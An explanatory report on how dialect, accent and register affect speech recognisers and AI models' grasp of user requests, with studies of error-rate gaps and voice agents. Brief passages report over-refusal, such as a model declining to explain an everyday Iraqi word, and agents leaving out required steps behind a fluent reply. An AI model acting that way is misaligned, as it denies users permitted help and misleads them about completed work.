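# How dialect, accent and register affect a model's grasp of what users want

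## What does a model need in order to work out what a user wants?

People increasingly give computers instructions in ordinary language, by typing to a chat assistant or by talking to a phone, a car or a customer-service line. Most of these products use a language model, a program trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to follow instructions. Most of that text is in a handful of languages and, within each, in the form taught in schools. Users' own language is more varied. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers do not use Standard American English. Two people who want the same thing may therefore ask for it in different words or sounds, and the same system may handle one request better than the other.

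### Dialect, accent and register

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar and vocabulary, tied to a region or community. In writing, it appears in word choice ("car park" for "parking lot"), spelling ("colour" for "color") and grammar ("Sarah and meself" for "Sarah and I"). An accent is only a way of pronouncing a language, so it doesn't show in typed text. A register is the style a speaker picks for a situation, such as formal, casual, blunt or indirect, and most people use several in a day. The standard variety is the form of a language that schools teach and that dominates training data, such as mainstream American English or Modern Standard Arabic. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech to train on, even if many people speak it.

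Dialect grammar is easy to mistake for error. African American English, a rule-governed dialect of American English, has a "be" that marks habitual action. Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* glosses "The kids be walkin' to the bus stop" as "The kids usually walk to the bus stop". Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, demonstrated the rule in 1998 with children of about five and six. She showed them Elmo eating cookies and Cookie Monster ill in bed with none. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", the speakers of African American English pointed to Cookie Monster, who habitually eats them, and the other children pointed to Elmo. When she asked "Who is eating cookies?", the speakers of African American English chose Elmo, which showed that they distinguished the two forms.

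A system that "corrects" "he be workin'" to "he is workin'" changes the meaning. Language Jones' *African American English and Cross Dialect Comprehension* (2018) adds that the original can even imply that he is not at work right now. Learners' mistakes are a different matter from dialect grammar, and *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a study of email assistants, tests the two separately. One set of its requests contains the mistakes of a second-language writer, and other sets use the documented grammar of particular Englishes.

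### Literal meaning and the act behind it

A listener needs more than the words and grammar of a sentence to work out what a speaker wants. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the locutionary act of uttering a meaningful sentence from the illocutionary act the speaker performs in uttering it, such as promising, warning or requesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Philosophers call what is said the content of an utterance, and the kind of act the speaker performs its force. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" have the same content but differ in force.

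Speakers often use a sentence whose form suggests one act to perform another. In *Indirect speech acts*, Searle (1979) gives the example "I want you to do it", where the speaker makes a request by making a statement. Similarly, a speaker can request the salt by asking "Can you pass the salt?", which is literally a question about ability. A guest who answers "yes" and goes on eating has understood the words but not the request.

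When someone at a dinner table asks "Can you pass the salt?", the listener's ability is hardly in doubt, so a real inquiry about it would be odd. But being able to pass the salt is a precondition for passing it, and someone who wants the salt has a reason to raise that precondition, so a request is the best explanation of the question. Hearers need less of this reasoning because "can you" is such a common way to ask, and adding "please" rules out the literal reading. Other hints have no such convention behind them. In *Indirect Speech Acts*, Ruytenbeek compares "Can you open the window?" with "It's cold in here", which works as a request to close the window only if a window is open and the listener is in a position to close it. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) tests models on hints that depend on circumstances in this way, in English and Korean. It defines pragmatic understanding as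 the capacity to infer a speaker's intended meaning beyond the literal content, and supplies the social setting as a picture.

There is a limit to how much a listener should infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that asking whether someone intends to quit smoking is also a suggestion that they quit, since the question may only reveal a hope. The philosopher Rod Bertolet goes further and argues that no alleged indirect speech act requires a second act, and that the hearer just picks up clues to what the speaker wants. The two accounts differ little for an assistant asked "Can you pass the salt?", because both require it to work out a wish that the sentence does not state. The smoking question is harder to handle. An assistant will do things nobody asked for if it acts on every hint, but it will fail polite users if it waits for explicit commands.

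According to *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), some leading models come close to human performance on selected tests of implied meaning, while smaller ones often take the words literally.

### One request from sound to action

Suppose a woman who speaks African American English shares a calendar with her husband, and the calendar has dinner at seven every weekday. She tells a voice assistant, "He be working late. Can you move dinner to eight?" She wants every weekday dinner moved because he regularly works late.

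When a user speaks her request, a cascade system uses a speech recogniser to turn it into text, then passes the transcript to a language model. An audio-native system takes in the sound directly. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, explain that a recogniser of the classic design has two parts. An acoustic model scores how well candidate words fit the sound, and the recogniser's own language model scores how probable each word is next to its neighbours. An unfamiliar accent makes the acoustic model's scores less reliable, and unfamiliar grammar does the same to the language model's. For example, "he be working" is rare in the text the language model learned from, so the recogniser may choose "he'll be working" even when the sound fits both. *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition* attributes higher error rates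 for speakers of African American English to scarce training data for both parts. One wrong word can also lead to another. In Martin and Tang's example, a recogniser that mishears "melting" as "cooking" will then prefer "rice" to "ice".

If the system mistranscribes the request as "He'll be working late", even a competent language model working from that transcript will move only one dinner.

A typed request skips all this and starts at the next stage, where the model cuts the text into tokens, the words and fragments of words that it processes. A common word usually makes one token, but a spelling that was rare in training, such as "workin'", may break into several. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026), which covers dialects of German, Italian and Arabic, documents how dialect spellings alter these splits. A different split gives the model less familiar input, though the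 model may still understand the request.

The model must then interpret the request, and it can still go wrong here even with a flawless transcript. If it treats "be" as a slip for "is", it misreads the request and moves only tonight's dinner. If it takes "can you" literally, it replies that it can instead of doing what the user asked. Vocabulary can cause the same trouble. Oh and colleagues imagine a British user who tells a shopping agent to buy red pants and receives trousers instead of underwear. *Mizan*, a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), lists Iraqi "hwaya", meaning "many", and standard Arabic "hiwaya", meaning "hobby", as false friends. Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, so the two words can look identical on the page and a spelling checker would not flag the problem.

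Last, the system acts or declines. It may carry out only part of the request. Chen and colleagues saw email agents leave out required steps when users asked formally or indirectly. If she had asked the system to move dinner and notify her husband, for example, it might have moved dinner without notifying him, and a fluent reply could easily have hidden the omission.

Whether the system declines depends largely on safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This decision can also go wrong in two ways. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, as when one model in the Mizan tests would not explain the everyday Iraqi word for "good". Unsafe compliance is giving harmful help that the model would decline to give in the standard variety or in English. For example, a model might explain how to forge a prescription when asked in a low-resource language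 but refuse when asked in English. In such a case the model may have understood the request perfectly well, but its refusal did not carry over to the other language.

Several of these failures look the same to the user. The woman with the calendar sees that one dinner has moved, but she cannot tell whether the recogniser dropped her grammar, the language model misread it, or the agent found the repeating entry and changed only one date. A single success score does not show where a system failed either, so Chen and colleagues measure separately whether it found the right email, gave the right answer and took all the required actions.

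### What word error rate counts

For speech, the usual measure is word error rate. Software lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken, in whichever alignment needs the fewest changes, and computes

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words spoken. Added words raise the top of the fraction and leave N alone, so the rate can exceed 100%.

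A transcript can have a lower word error rate than another and still distort the meaning more. If a recogniser transcribes "Turn off the lights in the kitchen at ten" as "Turn off lights in a kitchen at ten uh", it has dropped one "the", replaced the other with "a" and added "uh". The error rate is 3/9, or 33%, but any assistant could still carry out the request. If it transcribes "He be working late" as "He'll be working late", it has replaced one word in four, so the rate is only 25%, but the sentence now describes a future event instead of a habit.

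Real speech recognisers have made this kind of error. Martin and Tang took 376 instances of habitual "be" and 2,974 of other uninflected "be" from interviews with African American speakers, and ran the recordings through two systems of the time. On single utterances, Google Cloud Speech got 33% of the habitual instances right and 72% of the others, while DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, got 8% and 39%. The difference held after they adjusted for noise, speaking speed and the amount of surrounding context. The systems are six years old, so the percentages are out of date. The objection to word error rate still holds, because it weighs every word equally and some words matter far more to the request than others. A gap in word error rate between two groups of speakers may therefore overstate or understate the gap in what they get done.

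### How researchers build matched requests

To test whether wording alone changes the outcome, researchers use matched requests, which are two versions of one request that have the same correct answer and differ only in dialect, accent or register. If a system succeeds on one and fails on the other, the difficulty of the underlying task cannot explain the difference. The results apply to users only if both versions really ask for the same thing and the altered one resembles what somebody would say, and it is hard to meet both conditions.

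A program that applies grammar rules gives the tightest control. Multi-VALUE, by Caleb Ziems and colleagues, applies grammatical features that linguists have documented in another variety to sentences in standard American English. Chen and colleagues used it to produce Indian, Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English, first masking names, addresses and times to keep them unchanged. Researchers can reproduce the output and vary how often the features appear.

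Its realism is weaker. Such programs typically rely on the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, a database of 235 grammatical features that doesn't cover spelling or vocabulary. When Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to rate how users would speak, their ratings of those features matched the atlas only 34% of the time. Reviewers also found that text built directly on the atlas was exaggerated and often dated. For example, one Irish version of a question about a linen closet contained "Thou have any tips". Chen and colleagues applied every feature at full density and describe the result as a deliberate worst case.

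Rules that convert text into dialect can also produce too little of it. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) describes applying rules taken from spoken Korean dialects to sentences in a written style. The rules produced dialect markers at 22% to 62% of the rate in real speech, because the written sentences had fewer places where the rules could apply. Raising the probability of each change to 100% did not close the gap, because the list of dialect markers was also too short. Rule-made text can therefore show that a system has trouble with certain grammar, but it is poor evidence of how often this would happen with real speakers.

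Paid speakers of a dialect can supply what conversion rules leave out. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents ReDial, a set of 1,216 pairs of reasoning problems. Thirteen paid speakers of African American English rewrote items from seven existing tests so that they sounded natural and kept every number and condition. People with a computer science background worked on the coding problems. The speakers edited one another's work for naturalness. People who do not speak the dialect then checked that the essential information had survived, and a language model flagged other possible errors for a human to inspect. The speakers revised faulty items until they passed.

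When Lin and colleagues used rules to insert dialect features, scores fell less than they did with the human rewrites. They conclude that rules miss the conversational habits of the dialect. That is plausible, but a person rewriting a logic puzzle may also change its length, emphasis or clarity in ways that have little to do with dialect, and a check for essential information will not catch all of those changes. Another weakness is that the prompts are examination problems, few of which resemble what people ask an assistant. Real users may also behave differently, since Lin and colleagues note that dialect speakers often feel forced to switch to standard English to get full use of the technology. Oh and colleagues also judge the method too expensive to scale.

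Using a language model to rewrite requests takes little work and suits register, for which no catalogue of rules exists. Chen and colleagues had a model write six candidates for each marked style. For indirect requests, the model used a list of 12 devices, including stating a wish, mentioning that one lacks a piece of information, and reporting that a third person had asked. Each candidate had to pass a program's check that the numbers were still there. It also had to pass a second model's check that it was a request for exactly the same information and had the intended style. For most styles, the second model also judged whether a person might have typed the candidate. Chen and colleagues also produced plain rewrites, without any marked style, to reveal any damage caused by rewriting itself.

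Two authors labelled 120 of these variants by hand. They agreed on every one about whether the intent was intact, but on only 80% about whether the text read as human. So the method is more reliable at preserving meaning than at producing realistic text. Using related models to write the variants, approve them and take the test is also somewhat circular, because it leaves out phrasings that none of them would produce. The problem is worse for dialect. Oh and colleagues found that even the best models drift back to standard grammar when told to avoid it, so the researchers had to apply the grammatical changes one at a time, using guidelines that native linguists had corrected.

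Native speakers can instead write items from scratch. Alseelawi and Aljumaily did so for Mizan because, they argue, a translated question measures the translator's output and carries over the original's cultural assumptions. They rejected candidate items that used obsolete or obscure local words. This method produces the most natural dialect of any written method, but the dialect and standard items no longer match. Mizan's 265 Iraqi items and 75 standard Arabic items are different questions, and only the Iraqi set includes a document-reading task, so a lower Iraqi score may reflect the dialect, the subject matter or the task. Each category also has only about fifty items, which makes its score uncertain by roughly ten points either way.

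Researchers can study accent by having a program read one sentence aloud in several synthetic voices. This varies the pronunciation while keeping the words, microphone and background noise constant, which no group of human speakers can quite match. But a synthetic accent contains only what the voice software learned to imitate, and it usually lacks the hesitations, restarts and overlapping talk of a real kitchen or car. Recordings of real people include these, but they also differ in topic, equipment and speaker as well as accent. Martin and Tang partly avoided this problem by comparing two uses of the same word within one collection of interviews, a method that requires knowing in advance which word to look for.

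## Do speech recognisers still make more errors on some accents?

The best-known evidence that speech recognisers make more errors on some accents comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). It tested the systems that Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft then offered on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using 2,141 clips from each group, matched on the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with rates of 27% and 15%. If an error rate above 50% makes a transcript useless, 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers were useless, against 1.6% of those for white speakers. Because the clips came from recordings of real people, these gaps may reflect differences in topic and equipment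 as well as accent.

Koenecke and colleagues traced the gap to the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that matches sounds to words. They found that 98% to 99% of the words each group spoke appeared somewhere in the systems' transcripts, so few words were missing from the systems' vocabularies. They then tested how predictable the sentences were by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words a language model chooses among. The companies' language models were secret, so they used three public ones, including GPT-2. GPT-2's perplexity averaged 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers' sentences should if anything have been easier to transcribe. Finally, they compared 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Across the five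 systems, the error rate on these phrases averaged about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers.

Since the words were identical, the difference must come from the sound, which includes the room, the microphone and the tape as well as the speaker's accent. The 206 phrases came from the same recordings as the rest of the material, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of accent from that of recording conditions.

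### Accent or recording quality?

The Black speakers lived in Princeville, North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. The white speakers all lived in California. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged that this confounded race with region, and that the Princeville interviewers had used cassette tape in 2004 while the other interviewers used digital recorders. They thought the tape was unlikely to have affected their main results.

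Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, tested that assumption with Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser. On a later release of the same archive, Whisper got 56% of words wrong on the Princeville tapes and 25% to 27% on interviews from two places in Georgia. They then tested it on 316 utterances from a documentary in which a professional crew interviewed Princeville residents in much the same way, and the error rate was 29%. If sound quality explains the whole difference, the poorer sound on the tapes nearly doubled the error rate at the site with the strongest dialect.

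The film is an imperfect control because people may speak more carefully on camera and an editor chose which sentences to keep. Princeville's language is also unusual. When Li and colleagues trained small language models on each site's transcripts, Princeville's were the hardest to predict from the others. They conclude that recording quality distorts the comparison but that a dialect gap remains.

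The Washington interviewers in the 2020 study used digital recorders, so cassette tape can't explain why the median error rate there was 31%, compared with 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites. The rate was only 20% in Rochester, where interviewers also recorded digitally. Speakers in Rochester used about five features of African American English per hundred words, compared with nine in Washington and 19 in Princeville. The Rochester result suggests that the systems had trouble with the dialect and its accent, not with Black speakers as such.

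Later studies have controlled the recordings better. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used archived recordings from one region, the Pacific Northwest, made with consistent equipment and with every speaker reading the same word list. The 2022 versions of four commercial systems had average error rates of 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama (a Native American people of Washington State) and 23% for Chicano speakers. However, each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could move an average by several points. IBM's system also did equally badly on African American and white speakers.

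*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, testing nine openly available recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading sentences from the same set of prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine. The most accurate system, the larger version of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. For Whisper large-v3 the rates were 10.2% and 9.4%, a difference that may be due to chance. Whisper still made more errors than Qwen3-ASR on both groups, so its narrower gap is no reason for Black users to prefer it. These are phone recordings, so handsets and rooms may still vary between groups. Reading from a prompt also removes dialect grammar and probably softens the accent.

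So the tape recordings probably inflated the gap that Koenecke and colleagues measured, by an unknown amount, but a gap remains when speakers say the same words and are recorded digitally.

### Sixteen systems, 2021 to 2025

Many developers expect such gaps to close by themselves as recognisers grow and train on more speech. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* with 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 by organisations including OpenAI, Meta, Google, NVIDIA and Alibaba. The researchers reviewed 39 collections of accented English and kept four, which they divided into eight datasets. None of the systems' developers had used these collections in their own published tests.

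For each system and dataset they calculated

gap = WER (worst-served accent) − WER (standard accent)

The standard accent is mainstream American or, in the collection from Britain and Ireland, southern British. The worst-served accent is the one with the highest average error rate in the same dataset. If a system gets 5% of words wrong for American speakers and 25% for Vietnamese speakers, the gap is 20 percentage points.

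Over the whole period, the average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. Metzger and colleagues correlated the order of release with the size of the gap, where −1 would mean that every new system had a narrower gap than the one before. The decline was statistically significant in only two datasets, the British and Irish collection (−0.75) and a set of sentences read by second-language speakers (−0.60). In the British and Irish collection, though, the gap widened with each of the last four releases, and with the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, it was back at its average for the period.

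They also averaged the rise in error rate across all pairs of systems in which the later one did worse than the earlier one.

| Dataset | Worst-served accent | Average rise for that accent (points) | Average rise for the standard accent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read sentences | Vietnamese | 11.4* | 3.9 |
| L2-ARCTIC, unscripted | Korean | 9.8* | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
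| OpenSLR83, Britain and Ireland | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6* | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8* | 1.2 |
| ALLSSTAR, first sentence list | Nkore (Uganda) | 11.8* | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, second sentence list | Nkore (Uganda) | 14.1* | 2.7 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two accents. Part of the contrast arises because error rates for the standard accent are often close to zero, and rates that low tend to differ by only a few points between good systems.

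The most striking figure, a jump of 65 points on the second sentence list, comes from comparing Whisper large-v2, from December 2022, with MMS, which Meta released five months later to cover more than a thousand languages. Metzger and colleagues defend comparing systems from different teams by arguing that the field has long judged progress by a single error rate. That describes the field fairly, but no single product's users experienced the 65-point jump. Whisper did not get worse, and a company that used it for English had no particular reason to switch to MMS.

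Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper medium got 13.2% of words wrong on Indian-accented English, while large-v3, a newer and larger model, got 19.0% wrong. Large-v3 substituted fewer wrong words, but it added far more words that nobody had said. The rate of added words rose from 1.5% of the words spoken to 9.6%, often because the model got stuck repeating a phrase. Some of the invented text was fluent. When one speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", Whisper wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". On American and Canadian accents, its rate of added words stayed below 1%.

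Metzger and colleagues' datasets also limit what can be concluded from the gaps they found. Three of the four collections consist mainly of second-language speakers, many of them students at two American universities, and none covers African American English. Nearly everyone reads a standard text aloud, so the results are about accent and provide very little evidence about dialect. ALLSSTAR has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five for each, and picking the worst-served of so many small groups favours extreme results. In the unscripted dataset, the standard accent is represented by a single recording, made by one of the researchers. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the tests could easily miss a modest decline. The study is good evidence that the gap doesn't close reliably, but weaker evidence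 of how large it is for a typical speaker.

### Did the best available system improve?

Someone choosing a recogniser cares more about the best system available than about the average release, and here the results of Metzger and colleagues are mixed. For Vietnamese speakers in L2-ARCTIC, the most accurate system was a late release, Alibaba's second Qwen-Audio model, though it still left a gap of 10 points. On two of the ALLSSTAR datasets, however, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, from July 2025, did 7 and 10 points worse than versions of Whisper from 2022, even though it had led a public leaderboard with an error rate of about 5%. It transcribed a Nkore speaker's "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty", while the first Whisper got the sentence exactly right.

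The newest systems look better. Qwen3-ASR, which is not among the 16, got 7.8% of words wrong on Indian accents in Ginjala and colleagues' tests, well below any version of Whisper. Its error rates across six accent groups ranged from 4.4% to 8.0%. It also made fewer errors for Black speakers than any other system they tested. The best available service has therefore improved for these groups, but accuracy for white speakers has improved faster. Qwen3-ASR makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, a larger ratio than in the 2020 study.

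*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) covers long telephone-style conversations in many kinds of English, which are closer to ordinary use. Most systems had trouble with Singaporean, Chinese, Scottish and Indian accents, and had the least trouble with Australian and general American ones. NVIDIA's Parakeet V3 had a lower average error rate than the company's Canary-1B (9.2% compared with 11.2%) but a larger relative difference between its best and worst accents (48% compared with 26%). If each average falls about midway between the best and worst accents, Parakeet still made fewer errors on its worst accent than Canary did on its own worst. All users would then gain from switching from Canary to Parakeet, though unequally, but a report that gave only the relative gap would suggest the opposite.

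Background noise can bring back a gap between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR's error rate on Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate on Canadian accents did not rise. Silence was the problem for Whisper. When they inserted a pause equal to a quarter of the clip's length, its smallest version made about four times as many errors on African accents but hardly any more on Canadian ones. Everyday speech often includes pauses and background noise, so tests on clean recordings probably understate the error rates some users experience.

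### Sounds, grammar and vocabulary

African American English has regular pronunciations that shorten words. In consonant cluster reduction, a speaker drops the last consonant of a group, so "cold" sounds like "coal" and "test" like "tess". Speakers may also pronounce "-ing" as "-in". Shorter words are easier to confuse with others. For example, changing, adding or removing one sound in the reduced form of "test" can produce 21 other words, including "guess" and "ten".

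Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, measured how much shortened pronunciations affect recognition errors. They used software to detect shortened words in 34 hours of interviews from Washington, DC, and transcribed the interviews with wav2vec 2.0, an older recogniser. After they allowed for the word, speaker, age and gender, shortened pronunciations raised the error rate by 2 to 4 percentage points. This effect is small compared with the 30% to 53% error rates that other researchers have measured for the same recogniser on this dialect.

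The recogniser made fewer errors when Mojarad and Tang added a language model to give it context. Errors on the words they were studying fell from 12,734 to 8,283, and the share of those errors that were confusions with a similar-sounding word fell from 7.9% to 3.3%. But they had trained the language model on transcripts that included these same interviews, an advantage a commercial system would not have. The interviews also date from 1968 and 1969, and the dialect has changed since.

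Scott and colleagues also looked at vowels. Some speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, and the systems wrote "cot" when these speakers said "caught". Others pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. Scott and colleagues conclude that these vowel patterns cause the extra errors for African American speakers, but their own counts give this little support. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on those speakers, and only 13 coincided with one of the three features they tabulate. Consonant cluster reduction was slightly more common among their white speakers than among their African American ones. The evidence that pronunciation causes most of the gap is fairly strong, but nobody has shown which aspects of pronunciation matter most. Other candidates include rhythm, pitch and vowel length, all of which Koenecke and colleagues mention.

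Grammar contributes less to the average, because dialect grammar is rarer than dialect pronunciation. In a sample from the 2020 study, clips averaged 47 words and contained an average of 3.5 dialect features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar. When dialect grammar does occur, the language model can predict it very poorly. Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" and "are", and GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". Martin and Tang's test of habitual "be" showed the same weakness in actual transcripts. The 206 matched phrases could not have revealed it, because they had to be phrases that white speakers had also said.

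Only 1% to 2% of words are missing from the recognisers' vocabularies, but these may include the names and slang on which a request depends. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, quote a Gulf Coast resident whose phone doesn't recognise "chile", a form of "child", and calls the wrong person when a contact's name has Black cultural roots. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, note that the dialect's slang and pronunciation vary by region and generation, so a recogniser needs continual updating.

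### Why the usual benchmarks miss the gap

Most of the tests that developers run on new speech recognisers are not designed to show whether a system does worse on some accents. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English speech in the technical reports for the 16 systems they studied, and only 12 used a dataset explicitly concerned with accents. The reports for Microsoft's WavLM and for Meta's MMS and Omnilingual included no such evaluations, whereas every report included tests on mainstream American English, often in several settings.

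This matters most for systems built mainly for something other than English accuracy, such as covering more languages. Their developers do not expect record results in English and use the standard benchmarks mainly to check for serious failures. Those benchmarks quickly reveal a drop in accuracy on mainstream American speech but not on Irish or Ugandan speech.

An average error rate over many accents can hide a high error rate on one of them. If 2% of the words come from Irish speakers and the error rate on those words rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. MMS's developers used Common Voice, a large collection that includes many accents of English, but reported one average across all its accents and languages. OpenAI tested Whisper on the archive of African American speech that Koenecke and colleagues had used, but reported a single error rate for all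 the archive's sites.

Speech recognisers that do well on a standard test can still make many errors on other recordings. All nine systems in Ginjala and colleagues' study had error rates between 1.5% and 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. On the phone recordings of ordinary Americans, their error rates ranged from 4.7% to 32%. The system with the 32% rate, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on audiobooks, had one of the better scores on LibriSpeech, at 1.8%. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* that real accents, emotion, background noise and conversation cause failures that don't show up in tests on clean speech.

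### What repeated misrecognition does to users

Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and along the Gulf Coast between 2023 and 2025. Most were Black, Caribbean, Creole or Native American, and all said they spoke an underrepresented dialect. When a system failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites where the questionnaire offered these options, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words. In Atlanta, 58% said they modified their speech or switched to another way of speaking. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" to get an immediate response from Siri.

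Half of the participants, and 80% of those in Tucson, said they stopped using the technology. Liang and Wassink interpret this as giving it up completely. But all the participants reported using voice technology regularly, and the question asked what they did when a system failed, so some may have meant that they gave up on that occasion or dropped one product. The survey also has no comparison group. Speakers of standard English repeat themselves to their phones too, and without knowing how often, nobody can tell how much of the 83% is due to dialect.

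The interviews are stronger evidence about how people feel when speech recognition fails them. Many participants said that companies had not designed these systems for people like them, and some blamed themselves anyway. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," said one person in Atlanta. A participant in Tucson described always wondering "what am I doing wrong" despite knowing that the fault wasn't theirs. An earlier Google study, *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), similarly found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders.

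These habits may also make the problem harder for companies to notice. If people switch to a more standard accent when they speak to a device, its logs will contain fewer errors than their normal speech would have produced. The people who have the most trouble may not appear in the logs at all. Companies may still be able to get better data, since three quarters of Liang and Wassink's participants said they would provide voice samples to improve the systems, although one insisted on being paid.

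Transcription errors harm some people who may never see the transcripts. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that uses automatic transcripts to score how tutors talk to students. The recogniser made more errors on Black tutors' speech than on white tutors', which made the scoring less accurate for Black tutors. In transcripts typed by people, Black tutors' teaching talk was of higher quality than white tutors', but this advantage disappeared in the automatic transcripts.

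## Does mishearing change what a voice agent does?

A voice agent holds a spoken conversation and acts on it, for example by finding a caller's booking and changing the flight. Word error rate counts every word equally, so an error that ruins the task may barely raise it. If a caller speaks 150 words and the recogniser gets only one character of a spelled-out booking code wrong, the word error rate is under 1%, but the agent will find somebody else's booking or none.

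### Names, codes and addresses

The words a task depends on are a small share of what people say. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, scored 10,776 words, including 183 names. Deepgram, the system that had the most trouble with names, got them right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, but this added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate. Much of the trouble came from whispered messages and recordings made near a fan. In quiet recordings, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

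When a request contains several exact values, such as dosages or file paths, getting one wrong is often enough to spoil it. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) uses 300 recordings with about five such values each. Google's Chirp 3 had a word error rate of 5.8% and got 89% of the values right, but it got every value right in only 60% of the recordings.

Speech recognisers also make more mistakes with people whose main language isn't English. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (2026) tested 15 recognisers on recordings of 78 people in the United States reading out San Francisco street names. The recognisers had low error rates on general speech but got about four in ten of the names wrong. According to Together AI's *How speech models fail*, accuracy was 64% for people who speak only English and 46% for those with another primary language. The researchers estimate that a taxi service relying on these transcripts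 would send the average pickup 1.26 miles off course. The study used real voices, unlike most tests of whole voice agents.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often voice agents transcribed names, dates and codes correctly and how often they completed the caller's task. Across seven cascade systems, the two rates had a correlation of 0.93. Systems that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks on average, and the others completed 60%. Seven systems is a small sample, and they also differ in their language models. Two use the same recogniser, Deepgram's Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 60.9% of tasks and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 46.5%. Many tasks therefore require the agent to hear a code correctly, but an agent that does so may still use the code wrongly.

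### What each design can recover

In a cascade system, the language model usually receives only the recogniser's transcript. It can correct an error that the context reveals, such as "charge" for "change" in "I'd like to charge my flight to Tuesday". But context doesn't reveal a wrong digit in a booking code or a wrong name in a fluent sentence. *The Proper Noun Problem in Speech Recognition*, an article in Speech Technology, reports that dictating "Ainu", the name of a people of northern Japan, produced "I knew".

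An audio-native system keeps the sound, so its model can in principle use the rest of the call to work out whether the caller said "fifteen" or "fifty". But developers have no intermediate transcript to inspect and can't simply replace a weak recogniser. According to *MTVA-Bench* (2026), voice agents in commercial use are usually cascades.

Some audio-native models behave much like cascades. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared the answers of Ultravox, an audio-native model, with those of a cascade built on the same language model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.93 for sorting news stories by topic and 0.78 for common-sense questions. Two cascades with recognisers of very different quality agreed at 0.93 or higher, so even a poor transcript kept nearly everything these tasks required. This may not hold for details such as a booking code,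 which a caller may give only once, because a news story contains many clues to its topic.

With either design, an agent can ask the caller to repeat something. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that hears "fifty Oak Street" when the caller said "fifteen". If the agent orders the delivery at once, the package goes to the wrong house, but it can prevent this by asking the caller to confirm the number. Ivry and colleagues would count a wrong order as a failure even if the agent later cancelled it, because some actions can't be undone. They would also fail an agent that guessed a missing number correctly without asking.

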